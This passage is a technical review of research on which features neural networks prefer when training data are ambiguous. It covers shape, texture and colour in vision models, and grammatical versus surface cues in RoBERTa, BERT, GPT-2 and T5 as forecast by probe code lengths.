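| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The parameter counts exactly match the order in which networks prefer the features. Basin flatness puts scale and shape in the wrong order. It does worse on faces, where the loss rises more steeply around the gender solution than around the age solution, even though networks prefer gender to age. The geometry explains the top and bottom of the ranking well but the middle less well, and the comparison covers only seven features in two datasets.

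A forecaster also can't use most of this geometry, because finding the basins and curves requires networks already trained to use each feature. Training those networks requires many images in which the features imply different labels. Parameter counts need only a set of labels for each feature, but they require training many networks, which takes far more computation than fitting a linear decoder to an untrained one. Scimeca and colleagues did not compare their counts with how decodable each feature was before training. Both approaches rank colour first, but nobody has shown that they would rank the other features in these images the same way.

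*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* gives a related account in which the amount of data also matters. An ideal learner picks the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the model needs compared with the true label probabilities. On a perfectly ambiguous training set, a model that uses colour and one that uses shape can both reach $D=0$. The simpler one then wins however large $N$ becomes, so collecting more data of the same kind would not change the outcome.

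Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace much of neural networks' preference for simple functions to the ReLU, the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero. They learned other activation functions for particular tasks and found that these could steer a network towards different image features. The agreement among Scimeca and colleagues' three architectures may therefore partly reflect what standard designs have in common.

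### Pretrained vision models

No test repeats Hermann and Lampinen's comparison on a large modern vision model. The closest is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and controlled how often the texture matched the object's class. They then trained a linear classifier on frozen features from several pretrained networks, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned from images paired with text. When the texture always matched the class, making the training set perfectly ambiguous, the classifiers predicted the object's class on 11% of conflict images (those whose object and texture indicated different classes) and the texture's class on 86%.

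The researchers also varied the strength of the overlay, which makes the texture easier or harder to pick up without changing how well it predicts the label. The table gives results for the perfectly ambiguous set, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

| Strength of overlay | Answers following the object | Answers following the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 79% |
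| 0.35 | 11% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 8% | 90% |

This result fits the idea that ease of extraction drives the choice, and it shows a graded effect where Hermann and Lampinen had only a ranking. But the numbers are averages over seven representations, one of which is raw pixels, so they don't show how DINOv2 or OpenCLIP behaves on its own. Texture also won at every strength, so always predicting texture would have identified the average winner as well as any measurement. The encoders stayed frozen, whereas fine-tuning changes the whole network.

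In a related experiment on handwritten digits with textures, Park and colleagues did find that probes were useful for prediction. Texture was highly decodable from all the representations, but the decodability of shape varied considerably. Shape decodability predicted how well a classifier would do on conflict images after training in which texture was unreliable. Predicting how well a classifier can use shape once the shortcut is gone is different from predicting which of two equally good features it will use.

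They also trained whole networks, a small convolutional one and ResNet-18, in two stages. In the first stage, the texture matched the class only at chance level, and the networks followed the object in 31% of conflict images and the texture in 7%. The second stage used images with a highly predictive texture. After one pass through them, the networks followed the object in 5% of conflict images and the texture in 83%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture every time. So the feature a network uses before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the one it will use afterwards, at least for small networks and a strong artificial cue.

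Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure that takes the whole network into account. It uses a matrix $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, whose entries measure how much a small training step on one image would change the network's output on another. For a list $g$ of labels, one per image, they define the availability of the labels as

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

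where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. Availability is high when a step on one image also moves the output in the right direction on other images with the same label, so the network learns those labels quickly. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from land birds and, separately, to recognise blond hair in portraits. In both cases, the labels that followed the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on test images, so this explains an outcome they already knew. They also warn that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

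Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, but on photographs, Park and colleagues' classifiers favoured texture over the object. Texture was a fine pattern inside a shape in the first case and covered the whole photograph in the second. Texture therefore has no fixed place in the ranking, and ease of extraction has to be measured on the actual training images.

Studies disagree about whether networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, prefer texture to shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues gave objects of one category the texture of another and found that convolutional networks usually classified the images by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed features one at a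 time instead of putting them in conflict, and found no inherent texture bias and a strong reliance on local shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compared two test sets on the same ResNet-50. The usual conflict images gave a texture preference of 0.77, and a redesigned set gave 0.49. A forecast that a network will prefer texture could therefore look right or wrong depending on the test.

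*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four image datasets and found that Vision Transformers relied on them most and convolutional networks least. Higher learning rates, meaning larger steps in training, increased this reliance.

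## How much pretraining RoBERTa needs before it prefers grammar to surface cues

Scimeca and colleagues' networks all started from random weights, so their preference for colour came from the images, the architectures and the training procedure. A language model starts fine-tuning from pretrained weights, and more pretraining might change which of two features it uses. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining RoBERTa models on between a million and a billion words and then fine-tuning each one on ambiguous data. Their design comes from an old argument in linguistics about how children learn to ask questions.

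### Which verb moves to the front

English turns "My walrus can giggle" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A learner who has only seen sentences like this could adopt either of two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My walrus that will eat can giggle". The main-clause rule correctly moves "can", while the other rule produces "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear sentences that show which rule is correct, yet they all learn the main-clause rule, so they must be born with a preference for rules about grammatical structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Experiments based on it train a learner only on examples that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different results.

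*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) ran such an experiment on recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. It trained 1,200 networks on small artificial fragments of English, leaving out every question whose subject contained a clause. Only one of the six architectures, a GRU with attention, strongly preferred to move the main auxiliary. The plain GRU moved the first auxiliary nearly every time, and so did most networks of the two LSTM types.

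The researchers also trained linear probes on each network's encoding of the sentence. The probes identified the main auxiliary well in all the GRU and LSTM architectures, including those that usually moved the wrong auxiliary. The GRU with attention stood out because probes did poorly at recovering the sentence's fourth word from its encoding. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it generalised better because it ignored word order. That would fit the idea that a forecast must also measure the competing feature. The evidence is weak, though, because they did not probe for the first auxiliary, and a network with attention can also use information outside the final encoding.

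A preference on one task may not carry over to another. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen added a task in which networks changed sentences from past to present tense. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that matches the verb to its subject produces "swims", and one that matches it to the nearest noun produces "swim". Every sequential network that learned the task matched the verb to the nearest noun, including types that had moved the correct auxiliary when forming questions. Only a network whose structure followed the correct parse tree of each sentence used the grammatical rule on both tasks. How well a plain GRU could learn each rule did not predict which one it would pick, because on unambiguous data it reached 100% accuracy with both question rules and 91% with both agreement rules.

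None of these networks was pretrained on natural text. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each of four ambiguous tasks. They counted a pair of test sentences as correct only if BERT classified both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. On questions, all 20 runs scored above 99%. BERT might have learned during pretraining which questions are grammatical, so the tense task is more informative. Its label depended on whether the verb in a subordinate clause was in the past tense, an arbitrary rule that BERT had no reason to learn during pretraining. The median run still scored above 99%.

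BERT also usually followed the grammatical rule for "himself" and "themselves", but not for "any", which needs a negation in the right part of the sentence. The median score for "any" was about zero. In six runs, BERT consistently sorted the test sentences by a rule that Warstadt and Bowman had not listed, perhaps whether "any" came near the end. They also did not compare these results with a BERT that had no pretraining, so they could not measure how much of the preference came from pretraining.

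### Twenty ambiguous tasks

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to compare many pairs of features. It has four linguistic features, which depend on grammar, and five surface features, which depend on particular words, their positions, sentence length, or capitalization.

| Type | Feature | Question that determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Is there an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept"? |
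| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Is there an adjective? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it like "Sue is eager to sleep" and unlike "Sue is likely to sleep"? |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? |
| Surface | Length | Does the sentence exceed a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? |
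| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case, with capitals on the words? |

Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 perfectly ambiguous tasks with yes-or-no labels. In each of nine control tasks, one per feature, only that feature predicts the label. A model that fails a control task cannot use that feature, so its choice in an ambiguous task with that feature is not evidence of a preference.

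The next table shows sentences from the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content. A template program generated them, so they sound odd. The correct answer always follows the linguistic feature.

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
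| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

The "-ing" verb in the last sentence is in a subordinate clause, so a model has to find the main verb rather than just any word ending in "-ing". Unlike HANS, the test includes both target-only and spurious-only sentences.

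The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences and, where a feature depends on vocabulary, different key words. For example, a model trained to spot irregular verbs is tested on different irregular verbs. This makes it much harder to succeed by memorising words, as Hewitt and Liang's probes did with random tags. Warstadt and colleagues also tested each model on sentences from the new templates where both features agree, to check that the templates were not causing errors.

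The researchers summarise each test with a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels:

$$\text{LBS}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and a score of −1 means it always follows the surface feature. The test has equal numbers of both labels, so if the model makes errors equally often on each, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. A model that follows grammar on 90% of the sentences then scores 0.8.

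A score near zero is harder to interpret. A model that guesses would get one, and so would a model that follows each feature half the time. A model that predicts "yes" only when both features hold predicts "no" for every test sentence, which also counts as zero by the usual convention.

### From a million words to thirty billion

RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but an improved training procedure. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned all 13 models on every task, with three learning rates and different amounts of contrary evidence, for a total of 3,471 runs.

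Most models scored nearly perfectly on most control tasks. The exceptions were syntactic category and syntactic construction, on which models with fewer than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly. Even the models pretrained on a million words could learn to detect an irregular verb or the form of the main verb. When a model scored below 0.7 on a control task, the researchers dropped the matching ambiguous results from their overall comparison.

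On the ambiguous tasks, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. All the groups pretrained on less text favoured surface features overall. So for two of the linguistic features, models needed at least a thousand times as much text to prefer grammar as to pass the control task, and for the other two, at least ten times as much.

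To test how strongly the models relied on surface features, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the surface and linguistic features disagree, labelled according to grammar. They call this inoculation. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is only ten. The table shows how much inoculation was needed before the models began to rely more on the linguistic feature overall.

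| Words of pretraining | With no contrary examples | Share of contrary examples at which grammar takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface features | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface features | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface features | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface features | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, with a lean towards grammar | Switch already under way at 0% |

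So the preference for grammar was growing with pretraining before it was strong enough to decide the ambiguous tasks. A test without contrary examples would have put the models pretrained on 10 million and 1 billion words in the same group, although the 10-million-word models needed several times as many contrary examples.

Results for single pairs vary more than these averages suggest. When irregular verbs competed with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only ten contrary examples to adopt the grammatical rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only when 1% of the examples were contrary. The million-word models eventually stopped following title case but never learned to follow the verbs. Contrary examples can therefore make a model drop a shortcut without making it adopt the intended rule.

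### What the control tasks could not predict

The control tasks did not predict which feature a model would use. A model that passes the controls for both features may use either one. Most of the models preferred grammar to sentence length even without contrary examples, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. They also preferred word order and the presence of "the" to grammar, though less strongly. The control scores for length and title case were all close to the maximum, so they could not have been used to predict that the models would prefer grammar to length but title case to grammar.

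Passing a control task is necessary for a preference, and Warstadt and colleagues used it that way. Performance on a control task also differs from a probe's accuracy, because the whole network trains on the control data and might strengthen a feature that was only faintly present in its pretrained weights.

The size of the gap also depends on which features the researchers kept. In early experiments, they dropped several linguistic features that their models did not represent. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only RoBERTa-base could learn from unambiguous data. MSGS therefore provides little evidence about features that take a long time to learn. The gap between representing and preferring those features might be smaller.

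The models also differ in more than the amount of pretraining text. The million-word models had 45 million parameters and the others had 125 million. There was only one RoBERTa-base model, and its text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words may therefore be partly due to the kind of text. The steady fall in the number of contrary examples between 10 million and 1 billion words is better evidence for the effect of quantity, since those models had the same size and sources.

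### Code lengths in the same models

If models come to prefer grammar because it becomes easier to extract, code lengths for linguistic features should keep falling long after probes can detect those features. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues had expected something like this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020). They ran ten probing tasks, of the kind Tenney and colleagues used on BERT, on the same 12 models (which they call MiniBERTas), RoBERTa-base and three untrained copies. The tasks included parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and semantic roles.

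Both measures improved early. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the probes' F1 scores reached 90% of their possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words of pretraining. Online code lengths had mostly fallen by the time RoBERTa had seen 100 million words, and those for syntactic features fell sooner. But scores on SuperGLUE, a set of harder language-understanding tasks, rose fastest beyond a billion words and had mostly not levelled off at 30 billion. The researchers saw no obvious difference between the curves for code length and ordinary probe scores, so code length did not show the late change in preference found with MSGS.

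This is a problem for code length as a predictor, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. In these models, total code length mostly followed the final probe's loss, which explains why it tracked the F1 scores so closely. Counting only the bits that describe the probe would not have helped, because they were generally fewest for the untrained models, from which the probe could learn almost nothing.

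Zhang and colleagues also did not measure the code length of any surface feature. If longer pretraining made title case harder to read out, the model's preference could change while the code for syntax stayed the same length. The ratio of the two code lengths, which Lovering and colleagues use to predict which feature a model will use, would reflect that change. The probing tasks also differed from the MSGS tasks, and Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each task's worst model got 0 and its best got 1. A small improvement late in pretraining would be hard to see on that scale, even if it was enough to change which of two closely matched features the model preferred.

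### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear, included 11 MSGS tasks as a surprise test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes 162 models from 31 teams, trained on either 10 million or 100 million words. One track also allowed other kinds of data. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), a paper on one of the entries, describes five of the MSGS tasks as unambiguous and six as ambiguous.

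The gap between representing a feature and preferring it also appeared in small models trained on different text, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained two models, with 16 million and 66 million parameters, on 10 million words. The models scored above 0.9 on the control tasks, except the one on syntactic construction, and lower on the ambiguous tasks.

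The best entries did better than one would expect from MSGS. The table gives the average MSGS scores for some of them and for two much larger reference models.

| Model | Pretraining text | Average MSGS score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | About 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 |
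| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 |

A positive score in these averages may not mean a preference for grammar, because the organisers averaged over all the subtasks in a benchmark, and these may include the five controls. RoBERTa-base scores close to 1 on the controls, so if they are included, its average of 0.24 implies about −0.35 to −0.4 on the ambiguous tasks, a clear preference for surface features. The larger ELC-BERT would then score slightly above zero on those tasks.

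The ranking of the models is easier to trust, provided they were all tested on the same tasks. ELC-BERT, which combines several later improvements to BERT's design, scored about twice as high as RoBERTa-base after pretraining on roughly 300 times less text. Contextualizer differs in its training method, which used samples from one source at a time and changed the order of the sources on each pass through the data. Llama 2 had far more text and parameters than RoBERTa-base and scored almost the same. It also differs in design, because it predicts the next word while RoBERTa fills in hidden ones. The number of words in pretraining predicts the preference for grammar fairly well among RoBERTa models, but poorly across models with different designs and training methods.

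## Code length as a forecast of reliance in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5

Instead of counting pretraining words, Lovering and colleagues based their forecast on measurements of each model. For every pair of features, they computed two online code lengths, one for the labels of the spurious feature $s$ and one for the labels of the target feature $t$, and took the ratio

$$\text{relative extractability}=\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

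where MDL stands for minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means that the target is the easier feature to extract. The second ingredient is the spurious-only rate, the share of spurious-only examples in the training set. According to the hypothesis, the higher the ratio, the fewer spurious-only examples a model needs before it stops relying on the spurious feature. If the ratio is high enough, it may need none.

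### Sequences of numbers

The first test used ten-number sequences like those of Jha and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers. The spurious feature was again the presence of a 2. Lovering and colleagues trained a small LSTM from random weights on 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. In further runs, they replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with ones containing only the spurious feature. The table gives code lengths in kilobits for four targets.

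| Target feature | Code length of the 2 | Code length of the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 occurs somewhere | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

The network made no errors when the target was the presence of a 1 and at least 0.1% of the training set (200 sequences) was spurious-only, but when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it still failed even with a large share of spurious-only sequences.

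This fits the hypothesis, but the experiment in effect compares one easy target with three very hard ones. The three hard ratios lie within a factor of three of each other and are more than 500 times smaller than the easy one. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with wider variation would have strengthened the result.

Two of the targets had code lengths above 200 kilobits, which is what the uniform code takes to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels. The researchers traced this to overfitting on the small early blocks, as Blier and Ollivier had seen on CIFAR-10. For those targets, the code length partly measures how confident an LSTM's wrong predictions are after training on a few hundred sequences. The shortest codes are affected by the first block, which contains 0.1% of the data and takes 0.2 kilobits whatever the feature. That is more than half of the 0.29 and 0.36 kilobits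 in the top row.

### Three grammatical rules

The main experiment used English sentences generated from templates, and the task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature was always whether the sentence obeys a particular rule:

- **Subject–verb agreement.** The verb must match its subject in number, even when another noun stands between them.
- **Negative polarity.** Words such as "ever" need a negation, or something like one, in the right part of the sentence.
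- **Filler-gap dependencies.** A verb such as "recognize" can lack an object only if a word such as "what" earlier in the sentence supplies it.

The researchers paired each rule with surface features, such as sentence length, certain words, the tense of the main verb, or whether nouns are singular. They made these features coincide with grammaticality in training. One example of each rule follows.

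| Rule | Spurious feature | Both features (grammatical) | Spurious only (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Polarity | There is a negation word | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
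| Filler-gap | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

This gave 20 pairs, seven for agreement, four for polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences. One of the nine has no added spurious feature. Lovering and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it, and T5 learned to turn one piece of text into another. For comparison, they included an LSTM whose only pretrained part was its GloVe word vectors, which ignore context.

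Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then introduced spurious-only sentences at rates of 0%, 0.1% (about two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds at each rate. They tested every model on 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 with only the spurious feature.

The sentence experiments had no target-only examples, because such sentences are hard to write. A correct use of "ever" arguably always contains a word such as "no" that a model could memorise. As with HANS, the test therefore can't distinguish a model that follows the target from one that needs both features. This seems to matter, because on the number sequences the LSTMs learned even the hard targets when both features were present, but not when only the target was. Success in the sentence experiments therefore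 means that the model no longer relies on the spurious feature alone.

### The calculation for two pairs

For polarity with negation words, the researchers measured the spurious feature by training a copy of BERT to separate spurious-only sentences ("The student who was not wrong ever resigned") from sentences with neither feature ("The student who was wrong ever resigned"). Both examples are ungrammatical and differ only in the word "not". The code length was 46 bits.

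To measure the target, they trained another copy to separate spurious-only sentences from those with both features ("No student who was wrong ever resigned"). Both kinds contain a negation, so the classifier has to detect whether the negation governs "ever", or something correlated with that in the templates. The code length was 225 bits. The ratio is 46/225, or 0.20, which implies that BERT will rely on the negation word and need a good deal of contrary evidence to stop.

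The forecast is different for agreement when the spurious feature is that the verb matches the noun just before it, the shortcut that McCoy, Frank and Linzen's recurrent networks adopted. In BERT, the code length is 305 bits for this shortcut and 113 for real agreement, a ratio of 2.70, so BERT should follow the real subject even if the training data are perfectly ambiguous. The table gives the code lengths in bits for both pairs of features in the four pretrained models.

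| Model | Polarity: spurious / target | Ratio | Agreement: spurious / target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46 / 225 | 0.20 | 305 / 113 | 2.70 |
| RoBERTa | 6 / 12 | 0.50 | 16 / 12 | 1.33 |
| GPT-2 | 48 / 345 | 0.14 | 348 / 463 | 0.75 |
| T5 | 123 / 245 | 0.50 | 198 / 149 | 1.33 |

For agreement, the measurement predicts that three models will use grammar and that GPT-2 will use the shortcut. Across all 20 pairs, the ratio is above 1 in seven for BERT, seven for T5, six for GPT-2 and five for RoBERTa. In these cases the forecast differs from the simple rule of always predicting the surface feature. Lovering and colleagues report that for pairs with high ratios, the models solved the task the right way even without spurious-only examples, contrary to the simple rule. But they plot the outcomes as curves and do not count how many individual forecasts were right.

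### How much contrary evidence a model needs

Lovering and colleagues first summarised each model's behaviour on a pair by the lowest spurious-only rate at which its F-score on the test set exceeded 0.99. If a model gets all the other test sentences right, the threshold allows at most 20 mistakes on the 1,000 spurious-only ones. All four pretrained models passed it at some rate on every pair, but the GloVe network passed it on only 11 of the 20.

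They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this rate and the code lengths. The correlation is 1 when two lists rank the pairs the same way, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation for the ratio, because an easier target should need less evidence. The "difference" column uses $\mathrm{MDL}(s)-\mathrm{MDL}(t)$ instead of the ratio.

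| Model | Target's code alone | Spurious feature's code alone | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ratio's correlation with reliance has the predicted sign in every model and is strong for BERT. The estimates are rough because they come from only 20 pairs. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT and −0.32 to −0.86 for T5, so the forecast may not work better for BERT than for T5. The outcome is also coarse, with only seven possible values.

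For RoBERTa, dividing the spurious feature's code length by the target's barely improves the forecast. The spurious feature's code length alone gives −0.73, and the ratio gives −0.74. RoBERTa's target code lengths all lie between 8 and 21 bits, while those of the spurious features run from 3 to 45, so the ratio mostly follows the spurious feature's code length. The rank correlation between the two, computed from the published code lengths, is about 0.95. The target's code length also adds little for GPT-2 (−0.45 without it, −0.50 with it), but it adds more for BERT and a lot for T5.

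### Why the difference might predict better than the ratio

In four of the five rows, the difference does at least as well as the ratio. There is a reason to expect this. For the ideal learner in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the feature with the shorter description wins on perfectly ambiguous data. Each spurious-only example then adds wasted bits to the cost of relying on the spurious feature, and the learner should switch once the added cost exceeds

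$$\mathrm{MDL}(t)-\mathrm{MDL}(s)$$

By this argument, the evidence needed depends on the difference between the two features' code lengths. Taking the difference also cancels the bits for the first block, which both code lengths share and which distort a ratio.

For BERT and the negation word, the difference is 225 − 46 = 179 bits. Suppose the training set has about 1,000 grammatical sentences with a negation word and $m$ ungrammatical ones. A model that uses only the negation word can at best learn the odds, and its wasted bits reach about 180 when $m$ is 27. That is 1.4% of 2,000 sentences, so BERT should pass the threshold between the 1% and 5% rates. This is only an illustration, because code lengths depend on the size of the set used to measure them, and nobody seems to have tested such forecasts on these pairs.

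*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* compared such a calculation with trained networks on images, estimating each feature's complexity by its online code length. Performance on data unlike the training set suggested that the ideal learner and the network had the same dominant feature. However, the networks moved continuously from one feature to another, while the calculation considered only models that use separate sets of features.

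### The published version uses another outcome

Two circulating versions of the paper report different correlations for the same experiments. During peer review, Lovering and colleagues replaced the threshold with the test F-score averaged over all seven spurious-only rates, which also reflects partial progress. A model that always follows the spurious feature would score about 0.67, and one that needs no contrary evidence would score 1. Since a high score now means good behaviour, the ratio should correlate positively with the score.

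They also began dropping any pair for which a model could not learn each feature on its own with at least 90% accuracy. For the pretrained models, this removed two of the 20 pairs, evidently the filler-gap pairs whose spurious feature is that all nouns are singular. BERT needed 3,421 and 3,200 bits to encode that feature, ten times as many as for any other spurious feature. The project page now gives the ratio's correlations with the new outcome. The table shows them along with the other columns from the published paper.

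| Model | Target's code alone | Spurious feature's code alone | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The general claim holds for all four pretrained models but not for the GloVe network, which needed a spurious-only rate of 50% on most of the pairs it could learn, leaving little variation to predict. BERT's correlation with the difference rises to 0.96. For RoBERTa, the ratio still adds almost no predictive power beyond the spurious feature's code length.

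For GPT-2, the ratio's predictive value depends heavily on the outcome measured. Across the 18 remaining pairs, the ratio correlates at 0.73 with the average F-score, but its correlation with the old threshold is only −0.29 and not statistically significant. The ratio is therefore of little use for predicting how many contrary examples GPT-2 needs to become nearly perfect.

In T5, the target's code length alone predicts much better than the ratio does (correlations of −0.91 and 0.57). Lovering and colleagues write that relative extractability explains behaviour better than either feature's code length in most cases, but T5 is a clear exception. Including the two dropped pairs changes the correlations in T5 to −0.57 for the target and 0.67 for the ratio. The shortcut in those pairs is almost impossible to learn, so a model may use the target even when the target is fairly hard, and only a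 measure that includes the shortcut can predict this. This favours the ratio, but the evidence comes from only two pairs.

There is a good reason to drop these pairs, however: if a model can't learn a feature at all, a simple accuracy score is enough to show it. In the remaining pairs, every feature can be learned to at least 90% accuracy, and Lovering and colleagues found that accuracy did not predict which feature a model would use.

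### Twenty pairs, but three rules

The 20 pairs used to compute the correlations share three target rules and a few sentence templates, so they are not independent observations. Several pairs, such as agreement with the nearest-noun shortcut, also appear twice, once with simple sentences and once with harder ones. Counting each repeated pair once leaves 13 combinations of a rule and a spurious feature, including the filler-gap set, which has no spurious feature added. A significance test that assumes 20 or 18 independent observations therefore overstates the certainty of the correlations.

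The T5 results show how this could inflate a correlation. All seven agreement targets have code lengths between 149 and 201 bits, and all four polarity targets are between 245 and 286. Filler-gap targets are between 321 and 537, except for the set with no added spurious feature, at 182. The correlation of −0.91 could therefore largely reflect the order of the three groups, with agreement easiest to extract, polarity next and filler-gap hardest.

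It is unclear how much the code lengths depend on the particular model. BERT and T5 differ in design and pretraining, but their code-length ratios rank the 20 pairs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 computed from the published values. Some features may be harder for any such network to extract from these sentences. If so, one model's code lengths would predict a second model's behaviour about as well as the second model's own. Lovering and colleagues did not report this comparison, which would show how much measuring the model to be trained improves the forecast.

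### Measuring by fine-tuning

Probes usually read a frozen network, but Lovering and colleagues trained their measuring classifiers "without freezing any parameters", so each training run on a block of data could change the whole pretrained network. The code length is short if the network can quickly learn to detect the feature by fine-tuning. This differs from Voita and Titov's code length, which they describe as capturing the "strength of the regularity in representations". A feature that a linear readout would miss could still have a short code if a few training steps make it detectable.

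This probably improves the forecast, because the measure allows for changes in the representations during fine-tuning, but it also changes what the experiment shows about pretraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that description length doesn't cleanly separate fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. It proposes using the difference between the online code length and the final model's code length. Without such a separation, a low code length for agreement in BERT doesn't show that pretraining had already made agreement easy for a classifier to extract.

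The forecast also uses a task similar to the one it predicts. For the target feature, the researchers trained a model to separate sentences with both features from spurious-only ones. The model must learn the same distinction in the main experiment, starting from the same pretrained weights. Unsurprisingly, a model that learns the distinction quickly when it is the whole task also learns it from fewer contrary examples. The forecast adds a comparison with the competing feature.

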